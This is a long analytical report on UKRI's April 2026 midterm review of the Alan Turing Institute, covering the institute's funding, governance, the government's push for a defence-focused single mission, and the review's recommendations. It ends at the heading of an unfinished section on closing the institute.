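# The 2026 UKRI Review of the Alan Turing Institute

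## The Alan Turing Institute, its funders and the £100m grant

In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most of the British government's research money, published the outcome of an independent review of the Alan Turing Institute. The institute is the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged value for money and strategic alignment (how closely the institute's work matches its funder's priorities for it) "not yet satisfactory". They asked for a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. Whether anyone could impose that mission depends on what kind of body the institute is and who funds it.

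### Origins, legal form and members

The idea for the institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the prime minister. In a June 2013 letter about the "Age of Algorithms", the council urged the government to work with universities and industry on a national centre for algorithms and the application of data science. The chancellor announced money for it in the 2014 budget, and the institute was founded in March 2015, with its headquarters in the British Library in London. AI was added to its remit in 2017, after Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended the change in a report to government on the British AI industry.

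The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has Members instead of shareholders. They hold certain reserved powers under its constitution. The Members are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays the institute's grant, and the five founding universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London). A joint venture agreement sets out the terms between them. Eight more universities joined as partners from 2018 (Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton), but they did not gain the same legal standing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists only EPSRC and the five founders as Members.

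It is less clear how the institute and the universities divide the work. The institute had about 440 staff of its own in 2024. Some run its defence and security research centres. Others belong to its Research Engineering Group, a team of software engineers and data scientists that EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) singled out for praise. Staff also organise Data Study Groups, which are short, intensive projects in which PhD students work on a real problem from a company, a government department or a charity.

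The universities supply much of the academic talent. In 2023 the institute counted more than 500 researchers in its community, all with links to a university, and some divide their time between the institute and their university. The institute also gives grants to partner institutions, which made up a quarter of its spending in 2024-25. To an academic at a founding university, it can seem much like another funder. C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a guide for Cambridge researchers, lists applying for the institute's funding and attending its seminars as the first ways to take part.

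The institute's role varied between two weather projects. It developed FastNet, a machine-learning forecasting model, jointly with the Met Office, the national weather service. It supported a Cambridge team working on Aardvark, which replaces the whole chain of conventional forecasting steps with one AI model. Some academics told the quinquennial panel that a single university could have done the institute's research without it, while others said the opposite.

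### The money

The government initially gave the institute £42m for five years and each founding university gave £5m, so the universities provided more than a third of the £67m total. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, added £10m for engineering research. In December 2018 UKRI announced another £48m for two research programmes. One was to apply AI and data science across four areas of science, industry and government, and the other was a collaboration with the British Library (University of Southampton, *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research*, 2018). Programme funding pays for particular research, while core funding pays for running costs such as rent, executives, lawyers and IT, along with some of the research.

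After the first five years, the core funding became precarious. The founding universities stopped contributing to it. EPSRC made a "short-term commitment", as UKRI's grant record *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22* calls it, then gave additional money for 2021/22 while officials considered putting the institute at the centre of a possible national AI programme. By 2023 EPSRC was paying £15m a year, one year at a time. The quinquennial panel thought this had harmed the institute, which could not build programmes lasting several years without taking on serious risk. The funder was therefore partly responsible for the failure to plan ahead, which matters for any later judgement of the institute's performance. The panel recommended a settlement of at least five years, at no less than £15m a year.

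The chancellor announced the £100m grant in the March 2024 budget, and EPSRC awarded it in May. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the grant runs from April 2024 to March 2029, starting at £18m in the first year and rising by £1m a year to £22m in 2028-29. The average of £20m a year is a third above the panel's minimum, before inflation. The grant includes the rent at the British Library. The April 2026 review arose because the grant came with a review midway through its term.

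The institute receives substantial public money besides the £100m grant. Its income in the year to March 2025 was £49.0m. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page for the institute shows £24.2m from government grants that year and £12.9m from government contracts, which together made up about three quarters of its income. The £18m instalment of the £100m grant was slightly less than half of this government money.

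Contract income is the part that has grown, up from £2.9m four years earlier. Most of that growth appears to come from defence and security work. Turing Innovations Limited, the trading subsidiary that receives income from the institute's defence and security partnership, took in £14.4m in 2024-25. Security agencies and the armed forces were therefore already a major source of the institute's income before any minister asked it to focus mainly on them.

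### Who answers to whom

The Secretary of State responsible for science answers to Parliament for the research budget. The department passes that budget to UKRI, which divides it among its seven research councils and two other bodies. One of those councils, EPSRC, pays the institute and checks how it uses the grant. The institute's trustees answer to EPSRC for the money and to the Charity Commission, the regulator, for how they run the charity.

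The chain is within the public sector as far down as EPSRC. Even there, ministers do not control everything. Under the Haldane principle, a long-standing British convention, they leave the choice among individual research proposals to experts. The £100m grant was an unusual case from the start, since a chancellor announced it in a budget. EPSRC is connected to the trustees by a grant with conditions, not by a line of command.

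The quinquennial panel set four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer account of the institute's strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. EPSRC was to release no more core money until the institute had met them or agreed a timetable for doing so. Governance was the most sensitive condition because the original joint venture agreement gave every board member a veto. In February 2024, three months before the award, the institute and its Members adopted a revised constitution. Each founding Member may still have one trustee, but there must now be at least as many trustees from outside the membership as Members' nominees, and an independent chair has the casting vote.

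A funder can also audit an organisation it supports or decline to renew its grant. In 2023, UKRI's auditors found that the institute could not show that staff costs charged to some projects reflected the hours people had worked, so they put its final expenditure statements under extra scrutiny before payment.

The Institute's trustees set its strategy, approve its budget and recruit its chief executive, and neither EPSRC nor a minister can overrule them on these matters. The trustees are bound by the charity's articles, which commit it to advancing education in the data sciences for the benefit of the public, chiefly by doing research, sharing knowledge and engaging with people outside the field. Defence research can fit within that purpose, as decades of it in British universities suggest, but the trustees have to be able to justify it as research or education. To change the purpose, the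 Members would have to vote for new wording and the Charity Commission would have to consent.

EPSRC's position is a little awkward because it both funds the Institute and is one of its Members. In 2024-25 Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC director who had overseen the quinquennial review, sat with the board as an advisory member rather than a trustee. This let EPSRC contribute to board discussions without a trustee's legal duties.

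Ministers have been careful to respect the institute's formal independence. In May 2025 the government told the House of Lords that the institute was independent and was handling its own realignment (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). Two months later the Secretary of State, who had no power to order changes, wrote to the institute's chair asking for a shift towards national security, defence and sovereign capability. In a written answer for the government that November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the letter as "proposing a set of changes" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

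A spokesperson for his department was blunter, telling Packer in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that the institute relied heavily on public funding, "so it is fair that we have some kind of input ...". The charity gets three quarters of its income from the state, so a proposal from the minister ultimately responsible for that funding is hard to treat as just advice. The trustees may refuse it, but they would have to be ready to lose the grant, including the money for rent.

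In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had sent the letter, and Jonathan Reynolds became Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. UKRI presumably now answers to Reynolds, because his department's remit begins with "foundational research", though the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not name UKRI. Responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, a separate government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. If UKRI does answer to Reynolds, the minister who oversees the Turing's funding is no longer in charge of the AI strategy it is supposed to serve.

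### Turing 2.0 and the three grand challenges

The £100m grant was meant to pay for *Turing 2.0*, a plan the institute had published a year earlier, in March 2023. Until then, the institute had organised its research into programmes that varied in size and structure and were only loosely tied to a set of common problems. *Turing 2.0* kept three broad goals (research, skills and an informed public conversation about AI) and proposed building the research around a few "grand challenges". Each grand challenge is a broad direction, such as better healthcare. It is divided into missions, which are narrower targets with a measurable result, and each mission has a portfolio of projects.

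To choose the challenges they applied three tests. There had to be a significant social or economic problem or opportunity. Data science and AI had to be capable of transforming the field. And Britain had to be in a position to build a lasting competitive advantage and to lead internationally, on the strength of unique assets, historical strengths or distinctive capabilities. Three fields passed:

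- **Health.** The case rested on an ageing population and rising costs, on the promise of predicting disease before it develops, and on Britain's large collections of patient data and strong medical research.
- **Environment and sustainability.** Here the institute pointed to climate change and the loss of species, to its own early work on forecasting, and to the data and expertise of bodies such as the Met Office and the British Antarctic Survey.
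- **Defence and national security.** The institute had worked with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies since 2017, and argued that AI was changing both cyber warfare and intelligence.

Defence passed the third test on different grounds from health and the environment. For those two, the institute argued that Britain had something other countries lacked. For defence, it argued that Britain needed a sovereign capability, one under its own control, and that the national institute ought to be able to support it. The defence argument holds even if other countries are better at the work. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to put defence first, although the institute ranked the three equally in 2023.

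The quinquennial panel liked the tighter focus but could not tell from the strategy which existing activities would stop. In 2024-25 the institute reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. It kept all three challenges. The remaining missions included AI defences for critical infrastructure such as power grids, environmental forecasting, and computer models of patients' hearts ("digital twins") that doctors could use to plan treatment. Some fundamental research also continued.

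UKRI had backed the same three-part plan. Its *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*, published when the chancellor made the award public in 2024, named health, the environment and defence as the challenges the institute's research would focus on, and gave none of them priority. Fifteen months into the grant, the Secretary of State wrote to propose that defence and security should come first.

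## What the April 2026 review found and asked for

UKRI published the outcome of the midterm review on 2 April 2026 in a statement of about 500 words. According to UKRI, the review was independent and assessed whether the institute was delivering "the focus, performance and strategic contribution expected of a national institute". The five-year grant was two years old, and on the agreed schedule EPSRC had paid £37m of the £100m.

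UKRI did not define the three tests. In their ordinary sense, focus is how many things the institute attempts, and performance is how well it does them. Strategic contribution is whether the country gets something from a national institute that it would not get from the same researchers working in their own universities. An organisation can do well on one test and badly on another, which is roughly what the review found.

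### Praise for the science, doubts about its use

UKRI credited the institute with "strong foundations" and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but gave no examples of the excellent work. It also praised the institute's people and partnerships, and acknowledged the value that "a strong national institute" can provide. This supports the idea of having such an institute, which some critics dispute, but UKRI did not say that Britain has a strong one now.

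The review found that the institute "must articulate a clear strategic purpose and strengthen delivery", and use its work more effectively in the national interest. It formally concluded that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The word "overall" makes this a judgement on the institute as a whole, so some programmes, perhaps those in defence, could have passed on their own. "Not yet" suggests the reviewers thought the institute could reach a satisfactory standard.

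UKRI criticised how the institute chose its work and what that work achieved, but reported no fault with the quality of the research. A team can publish first-rate papers and still deliver little if no government department or company uses them.

### The five recommendations

The panel first asked for a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". The institute was trying to do too much. It had three grand challenges of equal rank, plus goals for skills and public debate. EPSRC's page on the institute, last updated in June 2023, lists further jobs, including giving impartial advice to government, industry and civil society, and bringing together AI and data science researchers across the country. With one mission, researchers on a health or environment project would have to show what it contributes to resilience or security, or find funding elsewhere.

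How much work this would rule out depends mostly on the meaning of "resilience", since UKRI did not list anything that should stop. The word usually means a country's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Flood forecasts and software that protects power grids both help with that, so two of the missions the institute had kept could probably stay. A digital twin of a patient's heart is much harder to fit in, though a trustee who wanted to keep it could argue that a mission with security "at its core" may also include other work.

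The panel's formula also differs slightly from the one in the Secretary of State's letter of July 2025. The panel kept defence and security but replaced sovereign capability with resilience. The two ideas overlap, because a resilient country must survive shocks such as losing access to foreign technology, but resilience covers a good deal more civilian work.

The second recommendation was for "strengthened, transparent prioritisation and governance". The institute had clearly been setting priorities. It had decided to close, spin out or complete 78 projects, and had promised "a smaller number of projects with the potential for greater impact" in its 2024-25 annual report. The complaint is therefore more likely to be about how it chose, and whether outsiders could follow its reasoning. To meet the recommendation, the institute would need to publish its criteria for keeping or dropping a project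 and make clear who decides. The quinquennial panel had similarly been unable to tell from *Turing 2.0* which activities would end.

The fault in governance is harder to identify. The institute's revised constitution was only two years old, so if governance still needed strengthening, either the new rules were inadequate or people were not using them well. UKRI did not say which. The difference matters because the Members would probably have to agree to another rule change, whereas the trustees could improve their own practice at their next meeting.

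Third, the panel wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. UKRI used the word "reinstating", which implies that the institute once had such an arrangement and let it lapse, though UKRI did not say when or why. Even an institute with excellent science can benefit from outside advice, because journal referees and grant panels mostly judge one piece of work at a time. Outside advisers can look across the whole programme and tell the trustees that a good project does not belong there, or that a laboratory abroad has already overtaken it. For this to work, the institute would have to show its advisers the plans before the trustees approved them, and the advisers would need a way to report concerns that the executives ignored.

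The new mission would make such scrutiny harder. Some defence and intelligence work is secret, so some advisers would need security clearance, and they could publish less of their conclusions.

The fourth recommendation was for "strengthened engagement with key stakeholders, including representation on the board". UKRI did not name the stakeholders. They would include the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence agencies and the companies that run critical infrastructure if the worry is that the institute's work does not reach the people who need it, or universities outside the founding five if the worry is that the institute is not truly national. The earlier quinquennial panel had made a similar request. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* reported that the panel called the governance structure a "hindrance" and wanted a more diverse board that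 represented the wider field.

The trustees may be able to do this without changing the constitution again, because it already provides for trustees from outside the membership. But charity law requires trustees to act in the charity's interests, even against the wishes of whoever put them forward, so a defence official on the board could not vote for something just because the ministry wanted it. An advisory seat like EPSRC's avoids this problem but carries no vote.

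Finally, the panel asked for "a value for money framework agreed with" EPSRC. Such a framework would normally set out what the institute should achieve with the grant, how to measure it, and what to compare the cost with. The recommendation suggests that, two years and £37m into the grant, EPSRC and the institute had not adequately agreed on these points. Both are responsible, since EPSRC set the terms of the grant.

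It also makes the finding on value for money harder to interpret. The panel judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory", although it seems nobody had settled how to judge it. The reviewers must have applied a standard of their own, and UKRI did not say what it was. They may have meant that the institute cost too much for what it produced, or only that it could not show what it had achieved with the money. The second criticism is less serious, and better record-keeping might address it.

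### The timetable

UKRI said it would work with the incoming chief executive to help the institute develop a plan and a set of critical success factors by September 2026. These factors are the agreed results by which UKRI will judge whether the reforms are working. A success factor might be that a new group of scientific advisers has met and reported, whereas the value for money framework would be used to assess what the public gets for about £20m a year.

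Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that the new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May. This gave him about four months to produce a plan for the institute. The grant would then have about two and a half years left to run.

An independent assessment was to follow, but UKRI did not name the assessor or give a date, and its wording leaves some doubt about what the assessor would examine. An assessor working soon after September could judge whether the plan was good and the success factors demanding enough, but could say much less about whether the institute had improved, because there would have been little time to carry out the plan. UKRI had also promised to help develop the plan, so the assessor would partly be judging UKRI's own work.

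In April 2026 UKRI set a deadline but did not say what would happen if the institute missed it. The quinquennial panel, by contrast, had made further core funding depend on the institute meeting its conditions. UKRI's statement does not mention the £100m grant.

### Deane's statement and the institute's position

UKRI came closest to a warning in comments by Professor Charlotte Deane, its senior responsible owner for AI (the person accountable for its AI work). She said the review recognised the institute's value and potential but made clear that "significant change is needed in some areas". She also said UKRI would back new opportunities and was "prepared to make difficult changes where they are needed in the national interest".

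UKRI made the same pairing earlier in the statement, when it called for bold investment in new AI capability and for existing institutions to align fully with national need. A trustee could reasonably take this as a hint that UKRI has other uses for the money. But Deane did not threaten to withdraw the grant, and promised to work with the institute and its partners on the recommendations.

UKRI's announcement included no comment from the institute, and the reports by Research Live and the technology news site UKTN quoted only Deane. In UKRI's 2024 announcement, by contrast, Jean Innes, then the institute's chief executive, thanked the panel. That year's quinquennial report (EPSRC, 2024) also opened with written responses from the funder and from Innes, who called the new funding "a significant step towards long-term sustainability".

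In April 2026 the institute was between leaders. Innes had stepped down the year before, after reports of staff unrest and after Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State who had written the July letter, criticised the institute's strategy. Doug Gurr, the chair, had just left to lead the Competition and Markets Authority, and Williamson had not yet arrived. According to Research Live, the institute had also recently launched its own transformation programme.

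The institute had publicly conceded part of the argument before the panel reported, accepting a narrower programme and a bigger role in defence. In August 2025 Innes and Gurr replied to Kyle, and Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that they had agreed to his demand for more work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. Gurr's introduction to the 2024-25 annual report described a "newly focused" programme that would strengthen the country's "success and resilience". Making defence the core of a single mission would go further, and by April the two sides had yet to settle what would happen to the institute's other work.

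### How the press described the findings

UKTN ran the harshest of the trade headlines, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review*. UKRI did not use the word "unsatisfactory", though the quotation marks suggest it did. The headline also omits UKRI's "yet" and applies a finding about two aspects of the institute to the whole of it. The article itself is more accurate, and includes UKRI's exact phrase and the praise for the science.

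Research Live's headline kept the phrase "not yet satisfactory" and applied it to value for money, one of the two things UKRI had used it to describe. Digital Watch's headline, *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform*, was milder still, but close to UKRI's own summary that reform was needed "to deliver clearer focus, stronger governance and value for money".

Two other words from the headlines, "underperforming" and "fundamental", do not appear in UKRI's statement either. "Underperforming" is fair if it refers to delivery, which UKRI said the institute must strengthen, but as a description of the research it contradicts the finding of scientific excellence. "Fundamental" is arguably closer to the substance of the recommendations than UKRI's own, more moderate language. Deane spoke of change in "some areas", but the panel asked for a new mission, clearer ways of choosing projects,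 outside scrutiny, a different board and a new way of measuring value. Together, these changes would affect most of the institute.

### What UKRI did not publish

UKRI's 2024 announcement, *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, ended with a section for the quinquennial review report, and EPSRC published the full report as a PDF, so the public could read the panel's reasoning. The April 2026 announcement has no such section, and UKRI appears to have published only its own summary of the outcome. UKRI did not name the panel members, describe the evidence they considered, or say whether they scored the institute against any criteria.

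On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that "a midterm review" had found "positive progress" on value for money. The term "midterm review" fits the April panel, but the date and warmer tone fit the independent assessment due after September. If this was the April panel's report, UKRI's summary had made the findings sound worse than they were. However, the connection is too uncertain to treat the findings reported in November as a record of the institute's state in April.

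Without the April panel's reasoning, outsiders have to take much of the review on trust. UKRI called the review independent but also said it had conducted the review itself, and EPSRC's position as both funder and Member adds to the doubt about independence. The panel may still have judged entirely independently. Publishing the reviewers' names and interests is the usual way to show this, because it lets readers see whether they came from universities that compete with the institute for money or from defence bodies that would gain from the new mission.

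The finding on value for money is similarly hard to interpret without knowing which costs the panel counted and what it compared the institute with. The panel might have counted only the £100m grant, or also the institute's separate government contracts. It might have compared the institute with a university department, a government laboratory, or the institute's own 2023 plans, and these comparisons could easily give different answers.

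The largest gap concerns strategic alignment, because it is unclear whether the panel measured the institute against the three equal challenges that UKRI had backed in 2024 or the security focus that the Secretary of State proposed in July 2025. If the panel used the 2024 priorities, the institute had failed to deliver its own plan. If it used the 2025 ones, it was partly marking the institute down for work that its funder had agreed to fund, and the single mission would then result as much from a change in government policy as from the institute's own failings.

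## The government's case for a single security mission

The April 2026 panel asked for a mission built around security. Ministers had been asking for something similar since July 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed the idea in a letter to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported his central criterion, that the institute should do research that companies and individual universities cannot or would not choose to do.

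It is reasonable to ask whether a national institute adds to the AI research that UKRI already pays universities to do. If the institute employs or funds the same people to do similar work, the public pays for a second set of executives, lawyers and offices and gets little extra.

### Why security work might pass the test

Security research is awkward for a university. Academics build careers by publishing, and their departments recruit from all over the world, while secret work needs vetted staff, secure rooms and the trust of whoever owns the data. One national institute can pay for all that once and share it among many projects. Companies can do secret work too, but they usually want to own the result, and the government may then be unable to inspect or change a system it depends on.

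The institute's Smoke and Mirrors project illustrates the argument. Its researchers are building a tool to protect the control systems of power grids, water stations and transport networks. The tool runs a suspicious file inside a convincing imitation of an industrial control system. Any malware in the file attacks the decoy, and the tool reports what the malware tried to do and its probable aim, so that engineers can quarantine the file and fix the weakness. A single power company has little reason to pay for a defence that every other company could use, and a university team would struggle to test one without help from the people who run and guard the real systems. The institute has such help, and its annual report quotes a supporter of the work, identified only as "Andrew F", at the National Cyber Security Centre.

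Ministers also argued that the institute was spreading public money too thinly. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward just 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Even with nothing spent on rent or running costs, the first £18m instalment of the grant would give each of 104 projects about £170,000, perhaps enough for one or two researchers, compared with about £820,000 for each of 22. The institute had other income, so the real sums were larger, but the ratio would be much the same. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, also accused the institute of spreading itself too thin, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025).

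The government made its case soon after Keir Starmer, the prime minister, committed Britain to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. A government defence review had also called for greater use of autonomy and AI as "an immediate priority". Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that Britain was in an AI arms race and that the institute's shift was a good idea, but he is not a neutral judge because Palantir sells software to the armed forces.

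Ministers may also have had an accounting motive. The NATO target allows up to 1.5% of national income for security in a broad sense. When the BBC asked whether money for the institute would count, Downing Street replied that this portion would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society". The reply suggests, without confirming, that research labelled as security could help the government meet a target it had already committed to.

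Kyle's successors have kept the same reasoning but put more emphasis on resilience. Before the October 2026 budget, the government said the economic benefits of AI would come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Kyle's letter

Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* that Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Its other research "would need to be reoriented" to support that focus and strengthen Britain's sovereign AI, meaning AI the country can inspect, control and keep running without anyone else's permission. He also asked for closer relationships with the military and intelligence agencies, and for a leadership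 team that reflected the new purpose and had the background and sector knowledge to manage the change.

Kyle said the institute should keep receiving the funding it needed to carry out its reforms and deliver *Turing 2.0*. The government would keep research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply it with new research problems. But he suggested a review of the institute's "longer-term funding arrangement" as early as 2026, and said further investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter.

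The letter was not entirely consistent, because Kyle promised money for the three equal challenges of *Turing 2.0* while asking the institute to put one of them first. A trustee could have read him as saying that health and environmental work might survive if it served sovereign capability, or that it would have to make way.

Kyle appears to have sent only one letter, in July 2025. The text dated 15 August 2025 is the institute's reply, signed by Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes. Ministers referred only to the July letter in parliamentary answers that September and November. The pressure seems to have begun earlier. Times Higher Education reported that employees had accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research.

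Kyle moved to the business department in September's reshuffle, but the government kept his policy. On 18 September Lord Vallance of Balham answered a written question in the House of Lords about whether the institute was meeting the terms of its £100m grant, including its delivery plans, annual reviews and performance indicators. He said it had made progress with its reforms but had to take further steps away from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model". He also said the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the Secretary of State's vision (Parallel Parliament). He did not give any indicators or describe any annual review.

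### The institute's reply and the 78 projects

Innes and Gurr accepted most of what Kyle asked for. They promised to "step up" defence work and called it the institute's duty "at this time of national need". They adopted his test almost word for word. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they had already set up a working group of senior officials and institute staff, which had chosen some initial areas of work, and they planned closer ties with the defence and security community "at executive and board level".

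The institute's one reservation was that it would continue its high-impact work on health and the environment where this work supported the government's missions and "the interests of our philanthropic and private funders".

The institute decided to cut projects before Kyle wrote his letter, although Computer Weekly linked the closure of 78 projects to the letter and The Stack also presented the cuts as a result of his directive. The institute reviewed its projects during the 2024-25 financial year, which ended more than three months before Kyle wrote, and Girolami gave his figure of 22 surviving projects in April. That figure implies 82 closures out of 104 projects, slightly more than the 78 reported. In the annual report, Innes attributed the decision to the board's new strategy and to the conditions EPSRC had set after the quinquennial review.

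Some of the 78 projects had finished, and others could continue outside the institute because it spun them out, so it did not cancel all 78. Innes wrote that the decisions were "no reflection on the quality of the work". She said the crucial lesson of the institute's first ten years was the need to focus.

### The October 2025 programme

The institute launched its new science programme in late October 2025. Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that it would focus mainly on defence, national security, health and the environment, so the institute had kept all three grand challenges after Kyle's letter.

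The annual report names five missions in the new programme. Only one, Defending Critical National Infrastructure, which includes Smoke and Mirrors, is about defence and security. Two are about the environment, one on forecasting and the other on cutting carbon emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. The health mission includes digital twins of patients' hearts. The fifth, AI for Physical Systems, is fundamental research, and one of its tools can cut the time for a simulation from weeks to seconds.

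Counting missions understates the defence work, because the institute also had three defence research centres and growing income from defence contracts. It was also working with the National Air Traffic Services and the University of Exeter on an AI system to control a section of airspace in trials alongside human controllers, which it listed under defence. Still, the list did not amount to a single security mission.

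The language changed more. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) says the forecasting mission would now build "sovereign capability". This is fair, since a country that relies on foreign weather models could lose access to them. It also shows how easily existing research can be given a security rationale.

### Crawford's review

The board had also asked Blythe Crawford, a retired RAF air commodore who had commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise it on defence. He was to work with a group of defence and security experts. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025), his job was to explore "how the institute can best support" the government's AI ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence. His brief did not include whether defence should take priority over health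 or the environment.

Crawford was due to report in November 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published his recommendations. This makes it hard to tell whether he influenced the mission the April panel proposed.

On 17 November he told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that he worked for Tiberius Aerospace, a defence start-up, and had been at the Ministry of Defence until the week before (*Oral evidence*, 2025). By that account he was still at the ministry when the institute announced his commission, and had joined a defence company by the time his advice was due. A retired officer is an obvious person to ask about what the armed forces need, but the institute might later work with both his old employer and his new one, so it should have published his advice, or at least a summary.

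Crawford told the committee that defence needed "a whole-nation approach" built on national resilience, and gave the example of Ukrainian furniture makers switching from wardrobes to drone frames. He was talking about manufacturing, and "resilience" was a common word in Whitehall by then, so he was not necessarily echoing the April panel's use of "national resilience".

### Does focus have to mean defence?

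The case for the institute doing fewer things is strong, regardless of Kyle's views. The quinquennial panel had welcomed a tighter focus in 2023, and the institute had reached the same view and acted on it before Kyle wrote. Ministers made the further case for putting defence first. That needs a separate argument, because an institute could focus just as tightly on another field, such as weather forecasting.

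Kyle's test doesn't settle the matter, because it can rule out weak projects in any field but can't rank the strong ones across fields. FastNet, the forecasting model built with the Met Office, passes fairly well, because no single university runs the national weather service or has its data and forecasters. The heart project is a harder case. The institute's researchers automated the building of virtual hearts and tried the method on data from more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large medical research database. But they worked with King's College London and Imperial College London, and either university might have done much of this without a national institute.

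Some defence work also fails this test, because companies such as Palantir and Tiberius plainly want to build AI for the military. Kyle also compares the institute only with industry and individual universities, not with the rest of government. The AI Security Institute received another £120m in the October 2026 budget, more than the Turing's five-year grant. The government also announced £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. If the Turing moves further into AI security, ministers will have to explain why these bodies could not do the work. The Turing's role seems easiest to justify in protecting power grids and water systems, which overlaps little with testing chatbots or studying dangerous biology.

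The best reason for choosing defence in particular is urgency. Ministers believe that the threats to Britain have grown and that AI is changing warfare, and elected politicians are entitled to direct public money accordingly. Advocates of a broad institute would reply that disease and climate change are urgent too. This is a disagreement about national priorities, so neither side can settle it by citing the institute's record.

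If ministers are to set the priority, they need to state it clearly, and they had not clearly defined sovereign capability. At the November 2025 hearing, Liam Byrne MP asked Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, whether the government's national security strategy defined clearly enough the sovereign capabilities the country needs. "In all honesty, it does not," he replied. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, agreed that the term lacked detail. He suggested that sovereign capability in AI means being able to understand, test and govern systems as well as to build or own them, a definition that might include work such as checking a hospital's diagnostic software.

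Finkelstein also recommended an essay by Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State on "everythingism", the habit of expecting every policy to do everything, which hides the trade-offs and obscures what matters most. He thought there were touches of it in the security strategy. Ministers had accused the institute of much the same fault, and a mission based on a word as broad as "resilience" could bring it back.

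### Did the panel reach the mission on its own?

The midterm review had always been a term of the grant, so Kyle did not invent it to get his way. But Vallance had told Parliament in September 2025 that UKRI was helping to deliver the Secretary of State's vision, which makes it difficult to see UKRI as neutral when it commissioned a panel to judge the institute's strategic alignment.

UKRI was also planning the institute's future before it published the findings. According to UKRI (2026), its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told a board meeting on 21 January 2026 that talks were under way with the science department, the institute's leaders and the national security and defence community, and that the institute's next chief executive would help define its "new scope". Chapman also described a draft AI strategy with three parts: a "frontier" institute, separate from the Turing, on one or more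 sites; applied research, in which the Turing would play a key role; and work to get AI into use, led by the Hartree Centre, another UKRI body.

Some evidence suggests that the panel did not simply copy Kyle's letter. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, still described defence as one of three grand challenges and said the infrastructure mission sat within that framework (Parallel Parliament). The panel's "single purpose mission" went further. The panel also preferred resilience to sovereign capability and asked for outside scientific scrutiny, which had not been a theme of Kyle's public demands.

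Ministers most likely chose the direction, and the panel agreed with it, made it more precise and added its own conditions. The panel's members may well have been persuaded on the merits. But the review can't count as independent confirmation that Kyle was right, because UKRI has not published the alternatives they considered or said whether they were free to recommend a different mission, such as health. UKRI then adopted the panel's conclusion as its aim for the institute.

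### Could the trustees have said no?

Kyle acknowledged in his letter that the institute was independent, but said its reliance on public funding made it imperative to get value for that money. This is the government's basic answer to the charge of interference. It holds that ministers can choose what to fund while leaving the trustees free to make their own decisions.

This position is reasonable, within limits. Nobody has a right to a government grant, and trustees would be failing the charity if they ignored the likely loss of most of its income. But their duty to the charity's purposes means they cannot adopt a mission just because a minister wants it.

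In practice the trustees had some room to bargain. Between July 2025 and April 2026 they gave Kyle a working group, a new infrastructure mission and a review by a senior officer, but they kept work on health and the environment. There is no sign that EPSRC withheld any of the grant in response. In April 2026 EPSRC still had about £63m to pay, and the trustees also had to consider what would follow the grant.

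In November, Lloyd answered a question from a member of the Lords about what the government was doing to make sure the new cyber-defence work did not affect funding for the institute's other AI research. She offered no guarantee, and welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. If the trustees wanted to protect a project they had kept but ministers did not value, they would have to find someone else to pay for it. The institute's non-government income in 2024-25 was about £12m, which would not have covered the wages of its 440 or so staff.

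## The case for closing the institute or starting again

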